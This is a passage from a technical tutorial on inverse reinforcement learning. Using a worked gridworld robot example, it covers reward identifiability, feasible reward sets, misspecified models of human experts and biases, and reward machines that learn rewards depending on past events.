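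Adding a constant to every step's reward is shaping with a constant potential, and it leaves the best behaviour unchanged only if runs never end. An extra reward of 1 per cell would add 0.729 more to the return of the robot's long route than to that of the short one, because the long route passes through one more cell.

We can also learn little from the expert's choices about places the expert avoids. Suppose the wet cell is worth +10 but stepping into it gives a reward of −10. The short route then earns −10 + 9 + 0.81 = −0.19, and an optimal expert still goes the long way. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that, in general, the rewards in states an optimal expert never visits can take effectively any value, as long as the rewards for entering those states are low enough to keep the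 expert away. If no sequence of actions can reach a cell, its reward can be anything.

### What an optimal expert leaves open

With the goal fixed at g = 1, the optimal expert's inequality, 0.9w + 0.081g ≤ 0, becomes w ≤ −0.09. Weights of −0.1, −1 and −1,000 therefore explain the demonstrations equally well. Shaping can't account for this, because changing the weight changes the short route's return but not the long route's. The weights all fit because an exactly optimal expert shows which action is best but not by how much.

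Skalse and colleagues describe the whole range of alternatives for such an expert. A reward R₂ has the same optimal actions as the true reward exactly when there are numbers Ψ(s) for which

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a

with equality for the optimal actions and no others. Ψ is the value function under the new reward. For the robot, Ψ(start) = 0.729 and Ψ(wet cell) = w + 0.9, so the condition for the short route is 0.9(w + 0.9) < 0.729, or w < −0.09. The boundary itself drops out because the theorem assumes an expert who sometimes takes every optimal action, and at w = −0.09 the two routes tie.

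The choice among these weights doesn't matter for imitation on the original layout, because they all send the robot the long way. Skalse and Abate generalise this observation into a test. An application tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if all rewards that would produce the same data lead to the same result in the application. Computing an optimal policy for the expert's own environment passes this test, but computing one for a different environment may not.

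If a new wall lengthens the dry route to ten cells, the robot reaches the goal by that route at t = 11, for a return of 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.314.

| Weight on the wet cell | Short route | Original dry route | Ten-cell dry route | Best route on the new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.72 | 0.729 | 0.314 | through the water |
| −1 | −0.09 | 0.729 | 0.314 | dry |

The two routes have equal value when 0.9w + 0.81 = 0.314, or w ≈ −0.551. The demonstrations show only that w is at most −0.09, so w could lie on either side of this threshold, and more demonstrations on the old layout would not help. If a learner returns a single reward, its tie-breaking rule determines which side that reward falls on. Ng and Russell's widest-gap rule would pick the largest penalty its cap allows, so with a cap of 1 the robot would stay dry whatever the true weight.

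Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique, after an argument Robert Lucas published in 1976. People's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to their old decisions can fail to predict what they will do under a new policy. Cao and colleagues give this as their reason for wanting the specific reward an agent faces rather than just one that reproduces its behaviour.

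### What a noisy expert leaves open

Under maximum causal entropy, the odds between two actions depend on how much their values differ, so the expert's policy carries more information. Its equations give log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing Q as r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and rearranging,

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The demonstrations reveal π but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function ν of the state can take the place of V:

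r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

We can check this by substituting ν for V in the equation V(s) = log Σₐ exp(r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]). The exponent becomes log π(a | s) + ν(s), so the right-hand side is the logarithm of Σₐ π(a | s) exp ν(s). The probabilities add up to 1, so this equals ν(s), and ν solves the equation. With γ below 1 the equation has only one solution, so ν is the value function for this reward and π is its soft-optimal policy.

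The terms in ν are potential shaping with Φ = −ν, averaged over the next state. Setting ν = 0 gives log π, the reward that AIRL's first version converges to. Cao and colleagues count the remaining degrees of freedom. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves one free value per state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the identifiability results from finite to continuous state and action spaces.

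The robot has six unknown rewards, two for the choices at the start and one for each of the other four cells. Its policy provides one number, which leaves five degrees of freedom. Assuming that both choices at the start and both dry cells earn nothing removes four of these, so the remaining rewards, w and g, can lie anywhere on the line 0.9w + 0.081g = −ln 9. Raising g by 1 and lowering w by 0.09 moves along this line. This change is equivalent to shaping with a potential of −1 at the goal, −0.9 on the second dry cell, −0.81 on the first dry cell and on the wet cell, and −0.729 at the start.

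Points on the line can give different predictions for the ten-cell layout. Both g = 1 with w ≈ −2.53 and g = 10 with w ≈ −3.34 reproduce an expert who goes the long way nine times in ten. On the ten-cell layout, the log-odds of the short route are 0.9w + 0.496g. The predicted chance that the expert stays dry is therefore about 86% for the first pair and about 12% for the second, because the long delay loses more reward when the goal is more valuable.

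This is consistent with the theorem that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. It requires every transition to carry its own shaping term, including those through the new dry cells. If a learner gives those cells zero reward under both pairs, it drops those terms, and the two rewards are no longer shaped versions of each other.

Skalse and colleagues show that if the reward may also depend on the next state, it can also vary by what they call S′-redistribution, which is any change that preserves the average reward of each action over its possible outcomes. Their results below assume unlimited data from a known environment and, where the expert is noisy, a known level of randomness.

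| What the learner observes | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| A maximum causal entropy policy, or the noisy policy that Bayesian IRL assumes | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Trajectories from either of those policies | The same, plus the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| A policy that takes every optimal action | Any change that preserves the optimal actions |
| Trajectories from an optimal policy of that kind | Any change that preserves the optimal actions in the states it visits |

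S′-redistribution can ruin transfer even when the map stays the same. Suppose a slippery step lands in water half the time, and the true reward is −1 for water and 0 for dry ground, an average of −0.5. A reward of +12.625 for water and −13.625 for dry ground has the same average, so no expert's behaviour in this environment can distinguish the two. If the floor wears down and the step lands in water 90% of the time, the true average is −0.9 and the alternative's is +10. Skalse and colleagues prove that an alternative reward can produce any averages for the actions whose outcome probabilities have changed. The result doesn't apply to rewards that depend only on the state and action, because they can't vary with the next state.

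Other kinds of data are less ambiguous than demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares pairs of trajectory fragments and makes more mistakes when the fragments' returns are close. Unlimited such comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition, so they also remove the ambiguity due to shaping. The frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two returns are. Perfect comparisons determine less about the reward because they show only which return is higher.

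### Observing the expert under different conditions

Demonstrations from a second environment can remove the ambiguity that transfer exposes. Suppose the robot's true weights are g = 1 and w ≈ −2.53. On the ten-cell layout, the expert stays dry 86% of the time, which gives a second line, 0.9w + 0.496g ≈ −1.782. Subtracting the first line's equation from this one leaves 0.415g ≈ 0.415, so g ≈ 1, and substituting that into either equation gives w ≈ −2.53.

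Cao and colleagues prove that if two soft-optimal agents share a reward but face sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors, only one reward explains both agents' behaviour, up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this condition in terms of reward shaping. The true reward cannot be identified if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same alternative reward.

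Observing a second expert who differs only in discount factor is sometimes enough to identify the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats this case separately. On the robot's original layout, the log-odds of the short route are γ(w + γ(1 − γ)g), so the original expert, with γ = 0.9, reveals w + 0.09g. An expert with γ = 0.5 reveals w + 0.25g, and the two values together determine w and g. But an expert with γ = 0.1 reveals w + 0.09g again, which adds no information. Cao and colleagues show that two different discount factors always suffice in a class of problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, so whether two are enough depends on the environment.

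Environments that barely differ identify the reward in theory but not in practice. If the second layout adds just one dry cell, an error of 0.1 in the estimated log-odds shifts g by about 1.4, compared with 0.24 on the ten-cell layout. Cao and colleagues recommend checking this sensitivity using the singular values of the linear system. The approach also assumes that the expert wants the same things in both environments, and it requires extra demonstrations.

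Choosing the conditions deliberately is more efficient than waiting for them to vary. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds, such as a ranger who sets a patrol pattern and a poacher who reacts to it. The poacher's choices reveal only average rewards under the current patrol, and rewards that agree on those averages can imply very different responses to a different patrol. The paper proves that in some games, no algorithm that observes only a single fixed pair of policies can guarantee a near-optimal patrol with probability above one half, however long it observes them. The paper's own algorithm varies the patrol to test how the poacher responds. Its shortfall from the optimum shrinks in proportion to d/√K, up to logarithmic factors, for K interactions and d reward features, and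 no method can improve the dependence on K by more than logarithmic factors. The guarantee covers repeated one-shot games with linear rewards, but not tasks with a sequence of states.

A deadline helps identify the reward in much the same way as a second discount factor. On the last step, an expert with a known final payoff has only the immediate reward left to weigh, while earlier choices also reflect future rewards. If the reward function doesn't change over time, comparing early and late choices separates the effect of the immediate reward from that of future rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the reward up to a constant if the expert can be in any state just before the deadline and different action sequences divide the time among the states in sufficiently varied ways. In their example with three states, seven steps are enough.

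### Assuming more about the reward

Assumptions can take the place of extra observations. Economists often fix the reward of one action in every state, an approach Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. If r(s, a₀) is known, the closed form becomes

ν(s) = r(s, a₀) − log π(a₀ | s) + γE[ν(s′) | s, a₀]

which has exactly one solution. One known reward per state uses up the one free number per state. For the robot, though, this would mean stating the rewards of the wet cell and the goal in advance, and only the reward for choosing the short route would be left to learn.

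The second version of AIRL relies on a reward that depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues work out when such a reward can be identified. Two states are linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state. When transitions are deterministic, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. Fu and colleagues had given a similar condition, but Cao and colleagues point out that it leaves the role of the actions unclear and fails under some interpretations.

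On the robot's layout, the start links the wet cell to the first dry cell, and no other cells are linked. The state-only assumption therefore isn't enough to identify the reward, which is consistent with the line of solutions. If the robot could also wait in any cell, each cell would be linked to the next, and a soft-optimal expert's choices would identify the reward, because how long the expert stayed in each cell would supply the missing information.

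A state-only reward that explains the observed policy may not exist, because the policy has to satisfy roughly one equation for every state-action pair, with only one unknown for every state. When no exact solution exists, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares fit, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small. Restricting the reward to states can greatly reduce performance when actions matter, as with AIRL's cheetah, which scored about half as much under a state-only reward.

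A preference for simple rewards is a softer assumption. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to rewards that may change at every time step, where the ambiguity is worse because ν can also change at every step. They look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Finding the sparsest solution is a hard problem in general, but here a greedy method solves it exactly:

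1. Start at the end of the run and find the longest final stretch that a single unchanging reward can explain.
2. Record a change of reward at the beginning of that stretch.
3. Repeat from there until the start of the run.

Testing whether one reward can explain a stretch means solving a system of linear equations, and a bisection search keeps the number of tests low. When changes are counted back from the end, no valid explanation can place any of them earlier than the greedy choice does, so the greedy choice guarantees the smallest number of changes. More than one reward may still fit a given stretch, and the algorithm then picks any of them.

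Shehab and colleagues also look for rewards that can be generated from the fewest features. They place the rewards for all time steps side by side in a matrix, whose rank is the smallest number of features that can generate them. Minimising the rank directly is difficult, so they use a convex approximation. In their grid experiments, both kinds of prior produced rewards that were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods.

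Preferring simple rewards helps only if the true reward is simple in the chosen sense. Ng and Russell's penalty on the sum of absolute rewards also favours sparse solutions, and in the robot example it removed the goal's reward and kept the water's. No such rule can settle an example from Shehab and colleagues, in which an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A, because both explanations use a single nonzero reward.

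### Returning the whole set

Shehab and colleagues observe that there is no consensus on which member of the feasible reward set an algorithm should return. One response is to return the whole set. For the robot with g = 1 and an optimal expert, the output would be w ≤ −0.09. A designer could then see that the set contains weights on both sides of the −0.551 threshold, so the demonstrations don't determine what the robot should do on the ten-cell layout. Finding one policy that does well under every remaining reward is a separate problem.

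The set is convenient to compute with because its boundaries are linear in the reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend it to demonstrators who are all imperfect. Each one comes with a declared limit ε on how far their return falls short of the best possible. A reward r is feasible if there are numbers v(s) that satisfy

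v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state and action

E[v(s₀)] − (the demonstrator's return) ≤ ε for every demonstrator

Any v that satisfies the first line is at least as large as the best achievable value, so the second line limits each demonstrator's regret. Kim and colleagues also require the rewards to be nonnegative and add up to 1, and they multiply returns by 1 − γ, because a declared limit on regret is meaningful only if the scale is fixed. They don't need to assume anything about the form of the demonstrators' mistakes.

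Suppose that one robot driver always takes the long route and is within 0.05 of the best return, while a second always takes the short route and is within 0.6. With g = 1 fixing the scale, the first driver's behaviour implies w ≤ −0.034, and the second's implies −0.9w − 0.081 ≤ 0.6, or w ≥ −0.757. A mediocre demonstrator thus provides a lower bound that an optimal one could never provide. If the second driver is instead within 0.4 of the best return, the bound tightens to w ≥ −0.534, and every remaining weight sends the robot through the water on the ten-cell layout.

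That conclusion depends on the declared limit, ε. If the true weight is −0.8, the careless driver falls 0.639 short, so a declared limit of 0.4 excludes the true weight. Kim and colleagues' guarantees assume that ε is never set too low. Setting it too high keeps the true weight in the set but leaves more candidates alongside it.

Under that assumption, adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the largest regret that the true optimal policy could have under any reward still in the set. One bound on this regret is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a low declared limit. Another needs no near-optimal demonstrator, but the demonstrators' mistakes must be varied enough to rule out every badly wrong reward, and their declared limits must be nearly exact. Kim and colleagues also construct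 datasets on which a maximum entropy method and a method based on ranking the demonstrators keep a fixed error, even as the first bound becomes arbitrarily small. These datasets are worst cases chosen to show a difference between the methods, but the feasible-set approach also did better in experiments on a grid and on fine-tuning a language model.

A regret of zero under this measure means that the true optimal policy is optimal under every reward in the set, but other policies may be optimal as well. For example, the constant reward makes every policy optimal, and it always stays in the set because it satisfies every demonstrator's limit. Training a policy from the set therefore still requires a further rule for choosing a reward that separates good behaviour from bad.

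## What happens when the model of the expert is wrong

The feasible reward set is certain to contain the true reward only if the behavioural model is correct. Most IRL algorithms assume that the expert is optimal, maximises causal entropy, or follows the noisy Boltzmann-rational model used in Bayesian IRL. People depart systematically from all of these models, so collecting more demonstrations doesn't average out the errors.

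An expert can depart from the model by holding a mistaken belief. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that the student plans correctly has to conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline.

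People also discount the future inconsistently. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but some of them would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. A constant discount factor can't produce this switch, because each extra day of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + kt, can. With k = 0.2, the $110 in 31 days is worth 15.3 and the $100 in 30 days is worth 14.3, so the person prefers to wait. When the choice is immediate, the $100 today is worth 100 and the $110 tomorrow is worth 91.7, so the person takes the $100.

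An observer who misjudges the expert's attitude to risk can also infer the wrong reward. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) models loss aversion by replacing a gain of r with log(1 + r) and a loss of the same size with −c log(1 + r). With c = 2, a person refuses a gamble with equal chances of +4 and −4, and an observer who assumes the person is risk-neutral concludes that the losing outcome must be worse than −4. Even an unbiased expert can mislead the observer by selecting which recordings to hand over, for example only the safe runs.

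### A wrong discount factor

The robot example shows what a single wrong number can do. With a discount factor of d and g = 1, the short route earns dw + d² and the long route earns d³. The long route is therefore optimal only if

w ≤ −d(1 − d)

Suppose the expert uses a discount factor of d = 0.5 and always takes the long route, so the weight w is at most −0.25. An observer who assumes d = 0.9 accepts any w up to −0.09. If the observer chooses w = −0.1 and the robot then plans with d = 0.5, the short route appears to earn 0.2 and the long one 0.125, so the robot drives through the water.

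If the observer makes the opposite mistake, assuming 0.5 when the expert uses 0.9, it rejects all weights between −0.25 and −0.09, which may include the true weight.

When the expert is noisy, an observer who assumes the wrong d infers a precise but wrong weight. Let w = −1 and let the expert follow the maximum causal entropy model with d = 0.5. The log-odds of the short route are then −0.375. An observer who knows that g = 1 but assumes d = 0.9 solves 0.9w + 0.081 = −0.375 and gets w ≈ −0.507. On the original layout the error does no harm, because the long route is still better under the learned weight. On the ten-cell layout, a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 stays dry only if w is below about −0.551, so with the learned weight it goes through the water.

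### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In some cases a wrong model still leads to a good enough reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define when this happens. Let M(R) be the policy that the assumed model predicts for reward R, and B(R) the policy that the expert actually follows. Given unlimited data, the learner finds a reward for which M predicts the expert's policy. M is robust to the difference between M and B if four conditions hold:

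1. If M(R₁) = B(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the learner's reward is as good as the true one.
2. M can produce every policy that B can, so the learner never meets data that its model rules out.
3. If M(R₁) = M(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the model is precise enough when it is correct.
4. M and B are different.

"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The stricter condition holds exactly when a combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one reward into the other.

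It follows from these definitions that if M meets condition 3, it tolerates a different B exactly when B(R) = M(t(R)) for some t that replaces every reward with an equivalent one. In other words, the expert must behave as the model predicts for a reward equivalent to the expert's own.

| Assumed model | Experts for whom the optimal policies still come out right | Experts for whom the whole ranking still comes out right |
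|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No others | None, even when the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any who take every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often | Boltzmann-rational experts with a different β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Those who act as the model predicts for another reward with the same optimal policies | Maximum causal entropy experts with a different entropy weight |

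The optimality model tolerates nothing because rewards with the same optimal policies already produce the same behaviour under it. Replacing one such reward with another never yields a new kind of expert. (A few trivial environments, such as one with a single state and two actions, are exceptions to the entry about ranking.)

The Boltzmann model tolerates many errors about how the expert behaves, but not when the expert follows the causal entropy model and so values having options. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single exit worth 1, and another to a room with three exits worth 0.5 each. With γ = 0.9, a causal entropy expert chooses the second door about 63% of the time, although the first is better. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly concludes that the second room is worth more.

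A wrong temperature is harmless only on the layout where the observer recorded the behaviour. Suppose the robot's true weights are w = −0.5 and g = 1, and the expert is twice as consistent as the observer assumes. If the observer knows that g = 1, they estimate w = −0.91, which gives the true reward doubled and then shaped. This reward ranks the policies correctly on the original layout. On the ten-cell layout, however, the robot stays dry under the learned weight, even though the short route is better under the true weight.

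None of the standard models of the expert is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove this for the discount factor when a model's predictions don't change under shaping, and for the transition probabilities when they don't change under S′-redistribution. These conditions cover most natural candidates. Restricting the rewards can avoid the problem. For example, if only one transition carries reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

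### How much damage a small error does

Equivalence is all or nothing, so these results don't show whether a slightly wrong model yields only a slightly wrong reward. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that it would, at least for the discount factor and the transitions. Their longer 2024 analysis shows that this isn't guaranteed.

Skalse and Abate measure the resulting error in the reward with STARC metrics, a family of distances between reward functions. These metrics remove differences due to shaping and S′-redistribution, rescale both rewards to the same size, and then compare what remains. The distance runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, for opposite rewards. It gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret from using one reward in place of the other. A distance that compares the raw rewards value by value gives no such bounds, and Skalse and Abate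 criticise an earlier study of misspecification by Hong and colleagues for relying on one.

A model of the expert is ε-robust if the learned reward always lies within ε of the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong.

Shaping explains why. Suppose the expert discounts by γ and the learner by d. Shaping the reward with potential Φ never changes the expert's behaviour, but under the learner's discount factor it changes the return of a trajectory by

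−Φ(s₀) + (γ − d) Σₜ dᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁)

The sum no longer cancels. Even if its factor γ − d is tiny, Φ can be arbitrarily large, so two rewards that can't be told apart from the expert's behaviour may be at distance 1 from each other under d. The learner gives the same answer for both, so its answer must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

In the robot example, suppose g = 100 and w = −9.5. An expert with a discount factor of 0.9 earns 72.9 on the long route and 72.45 on the short one, so it takes the long route. With a discount factor of 0.89, it would earn 70.5 on the long route and 70.8 on the short one, so an observer who assumes 0.89 rules out the true reward. But if the observer knows that g = 1, the same mistake only moves the boundary for w from −0.09 to −0.098. The theorem is about the worst case over all rewards, and a limit on their size can make the error much less serious.

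Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous behavioural model is robust to small errors in the observed policy itself, which are unavoidable with finite data. With g = 0, a causal entropy expert goes long 50.2% of the time if w = −0.01 and 49.8% of the time if w = 0.01, so a tiny sampling error can reverse the sign of the inferred reward. Their proof relies on such near-zero rewards, which they suggest excluding by setting a minimum size.

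### Why simplicity can't separate goals from mistakes

If every fixed model of the expert is wrong, an obvious response is to infer the model and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't support this. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner. A planner p and a reward R explain a policy π if p(R) = π, and for every reward there is some planner that makes this true. The robot's expert, who always goes long, could be any of the following:

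| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the route with the highest return | w = −0.5, g = 1 |
| Chooses the route with the lowest return | w = 0.5, g = −1 |
| Goes long whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each of the expert's actions, 0 for all others |

More demonstrations can't help, because the argument already assumes that the learner knows the expert's whole policy. Watching the expert in many environments doesn't necessarily help either, although it does help with the ambiguity that remains when the model of the expert is correct. Without further assumptions, for any policy the learner adopts, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

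In machine learning, a preference for simple explanations usually resolves this kind of problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and argue that it doesn't help here:

1. Any pair that explains π also produces π, by applying the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
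2. A few lines of code turn π into a planner that ignores the reward, or into a reward that pays for the expert's own actions. These useless pairs are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be.
3. A sensible pair must also state which of the person's choices are mistakes, and how large each mistake is. This takes information that π doesn't contain.

The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and that individuals change their minds. The first two steps assume a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description.

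The negated pair, in the second row of the table, is harder to rule out. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward takes only a few symbols, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out the planner that ignores its input, but not the negated pair.

### Adding what behaviour leaves out

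People do infer each other's goals, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they didn't learn from observation. The paper calls these normative assumptions. Its result rules out learning goals from behaviour alone, but a modest assumption might be enough to make the rest learnable.

They also suggest looking at how the expert reaches a decision. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Her decision procedure would show which estimate she used, if the observer could tell what each part of it represents.

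A more conventional assumption is that the person has a particular bias. Chan and colleagues tested this on simulated people with known rewards. They changed one part of the planning equation at a time to produce biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, then computed the exact posterior over 64 candidate rewards in small random MDPs. They also used a grid world and a driving simulator. Treating a biased person as noisily rational could leave the observer worse off than ignoring the demonstrations. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still worked better than assuming noisy rationality.

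A biased person was often more informative than a rational one when the observer knew the bias exactly. In the random MDPs, this was true at some strength of every bias except the loss-averse distortion of rewards. In the robot example, suppose w is either −0.2 or −0.3. An optimal expert with a discount factor of 0.9 takes the long route in both cases, but a short-sighted expert with a discount factor of 0.5 takes the short one at −0.2 and the long one at −0.3, which reveals the weight. However, each simulated person had only one bias, whereas real people have many at once.

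Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias instead of specifying it. They represented the planner as a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of value iteration, and assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption can't exclude the negated pair, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the learner knows the person's reward for some tasks, trains the network on those, and then searches for the rewards that would make the trained network reproduce the person's behaviour on the other tasks. In the other version, the learner assumes that the person is close to optimal and infers the planner and rewards together.

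Learning the planner sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was a less accurate planner than an exact solver, and the resulting loss was much larger than the gain from learning the bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need to combine data with existing knowledge of human biases.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network on tasks with known rewards to predict the reward of a state directly from a person's behaviour, without using a planner. On the grid-world benchmark from Shah and colleagues, the method came close to the maximum score for every type of biased demonstrator. In a simulated task where a robot arm must pick up an object and place it at a goal, the demonstrations were only gestures towards the goal. A policy trained on the inferred reward closed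 82% of the initial distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods brought the object no closer.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method's policies approach the best expected return that the behaviour allows. The main condition is that people behave the same way during training and use. The method can need a lot of data. With misleading demonstrations of the pick-and-place task, it scored 0.78 out of 1 when trained on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labels each. Where the labelled states didn't cover everything a policy might try, the learned reward sometimes contained errors that the policy could exploit.

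The known rewards serve as a normative assumption here. In the experiments they came from the simulator, so every label was correct. For a person's own goals, someone would have to supply the labels, and Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how well the method works when these are estimated from stated preferences, sparse annotations or facial expressions.

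## Reward machines: rewards that depend on the past

The rewards so far depend on at most the current state, the action and the next state. Some tasks, such as "fetch coffee, then deliver it to the office", cannot be expressed with such a reward, so no amount of data or care in modelling the expert will recover one.

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) place this task on a 12 by 9 grid, where a robot observes only its own position. The robot starts at (4, 6), with a coffee machine one step to the left at (3, 6) and the office two steps down at (4, 4). Going left, right, then down twice should earn a reward of 1, while going straight down should earn nothing. But both runs end with the same move from (4, 5) into the office, so a reward that depends only on that move must be the same for both.

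A second reward at the coffee machine doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent earns c every time it enters the coffee cell and earns 1 for reaching the office, which ends the run. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose the only way from the coffee machine to the office is back through the starting cell.

| Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|
| Straight to the office | 0.81 |
| Coffee once, then the office | 0.9c + 0.656 |
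| Back and forth to the coffee machine forever | 4.74c |

If c is above 0.171, fetching coffee once is better than going straight to the office, but going back and forth forever is better still. At exactly 0.171, all three tie. To fetch coffee once, the robot has to turn left on its first visit to the starting cell and down on its second, but under a Markov reward, the best action in a cell is the same on every visit.

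Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that some tasks have no Markov reward. A simple example is a robot that passes through two corridors and must keep to the same side in both. Any Markov reward that makes both "always left" and "always right" optimal also makes either side optimal in each corridor, so switching sides is optimal too.

### The machine, its labels and the product

A reward machine adds a small memory to the reward. It has four parts:

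- U, a finite set of machine states, or nodes, one of which is the initial node;
- a set of propositions, which are events such as "at the coffee machine";
- δᵤ(u, ℓ), the node that follows node u when the robot observes label ℓ;
- δᵣ(u, ℓ), the reward for that transition.

A label lists the propositions that are true at a given step. Parac and colleagues use a variant in which the reward depends on the old and new nodes. Their machines also have an accepting node for success and a rejecting node for failures the robot can't recover from.

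The coffee task needs three nodes: u₀ for "no coffee yet", u₁ for "carrying coffee" and u₂ for "delivered". The label "coffee" leads from u₀ to u₁, and "office" leads from u₁ to u₂ and gives a reward of 1. All other combinations of node and label leave the node unchanged and give a reward of 0.

| Time | Cell | Label | Node before | Node after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 6) | none | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
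| 1 | (3, 6) | coffee | u₀ | u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 6) | none | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | (4, 5) | none | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | (4, 4) | office | u₁ | u₂ | 1 |

The discounted return is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. On the direct run, the robot reaches the office while the machine is still in u₀, so the robot gets no reward.

The labelling function L connects the reward machine to the environment by assigning a label to each state. For example, L(3, 6) is "coffee". The reward machine refers only to labels, so if someone moves the coffee maker to another room, only L has to change. But the labels have to preserve everything the reward depends on. If the robot's sensor gives the same label to coffee and tea, no reward machine can require coffee rather than tea.

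To plan with a reward machine, we combine it with the MDP into a product MDP. Its states are pairs (s, u), and taking action a leads from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with probability

T(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The reward for this step is δᵣ(u, L(s′)), which depends only on the present pair and the next cell, so it is Markovian again. The robot's two visits to the starting cell are now visits to two different states. At ((4, 6), u₀), going left first gives a return of 0.656, and going down first gives at most 0.531. At ((4, 6), u₁), going down gives 0.81. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can therefore solve the task, although it now has 324 states instead of 108.

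### Recovering a machine from a policy

Someone still has to design the machine, or an algorithm has to learn it. The difficulty of learning it depends on what the learner can observe. Icarte et al. (2019), in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, learn a machine from an agent's experience by searching for the one that best divides the problem into parts that need no memory. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) presents REMAP, an algorithm that queries a teacher for preferences and for checks of proposed machines. If the checks are exact, REMAP finds the smallest correct machine, and the number of queries grows only polynomially.

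In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner has neither the rewards nor a teacher. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows how to learn a reward machine from the expert's policy alone. The method assumes that the learner knows the labelling function, an upper bound on the number of nodes, and the MDP except for its reward. The expert follows the maximum causal entropy model in the product MDP, and only the expert knows the current node.

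Since the learner can't observe the node, it records the expert's behaviour after each sequence of labels. If σ is a label sequence that can lead to state s, the prefix tree policy is

π(a | s, σ) = π_product(a | s, δᵤ\*(σ))

where δᵤ\*(σ) is the node the machine reaches after σ. For the coffee robot, let n stand for a cell with no event, c for coffee and o for the office. At the starting cell, the expert usually goes left after the sequence n, and usually goes down after n, c, n.

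Two machines are policy-equivalent if their optimal policies produce the same prefix tree policy in the given environment. No learner can use this data to distinguish between such machines, so Shehab and colleagues aim to recover the true machine only up to policy equivalence. Among equivalent machines, they look for one with the fewest nodes.

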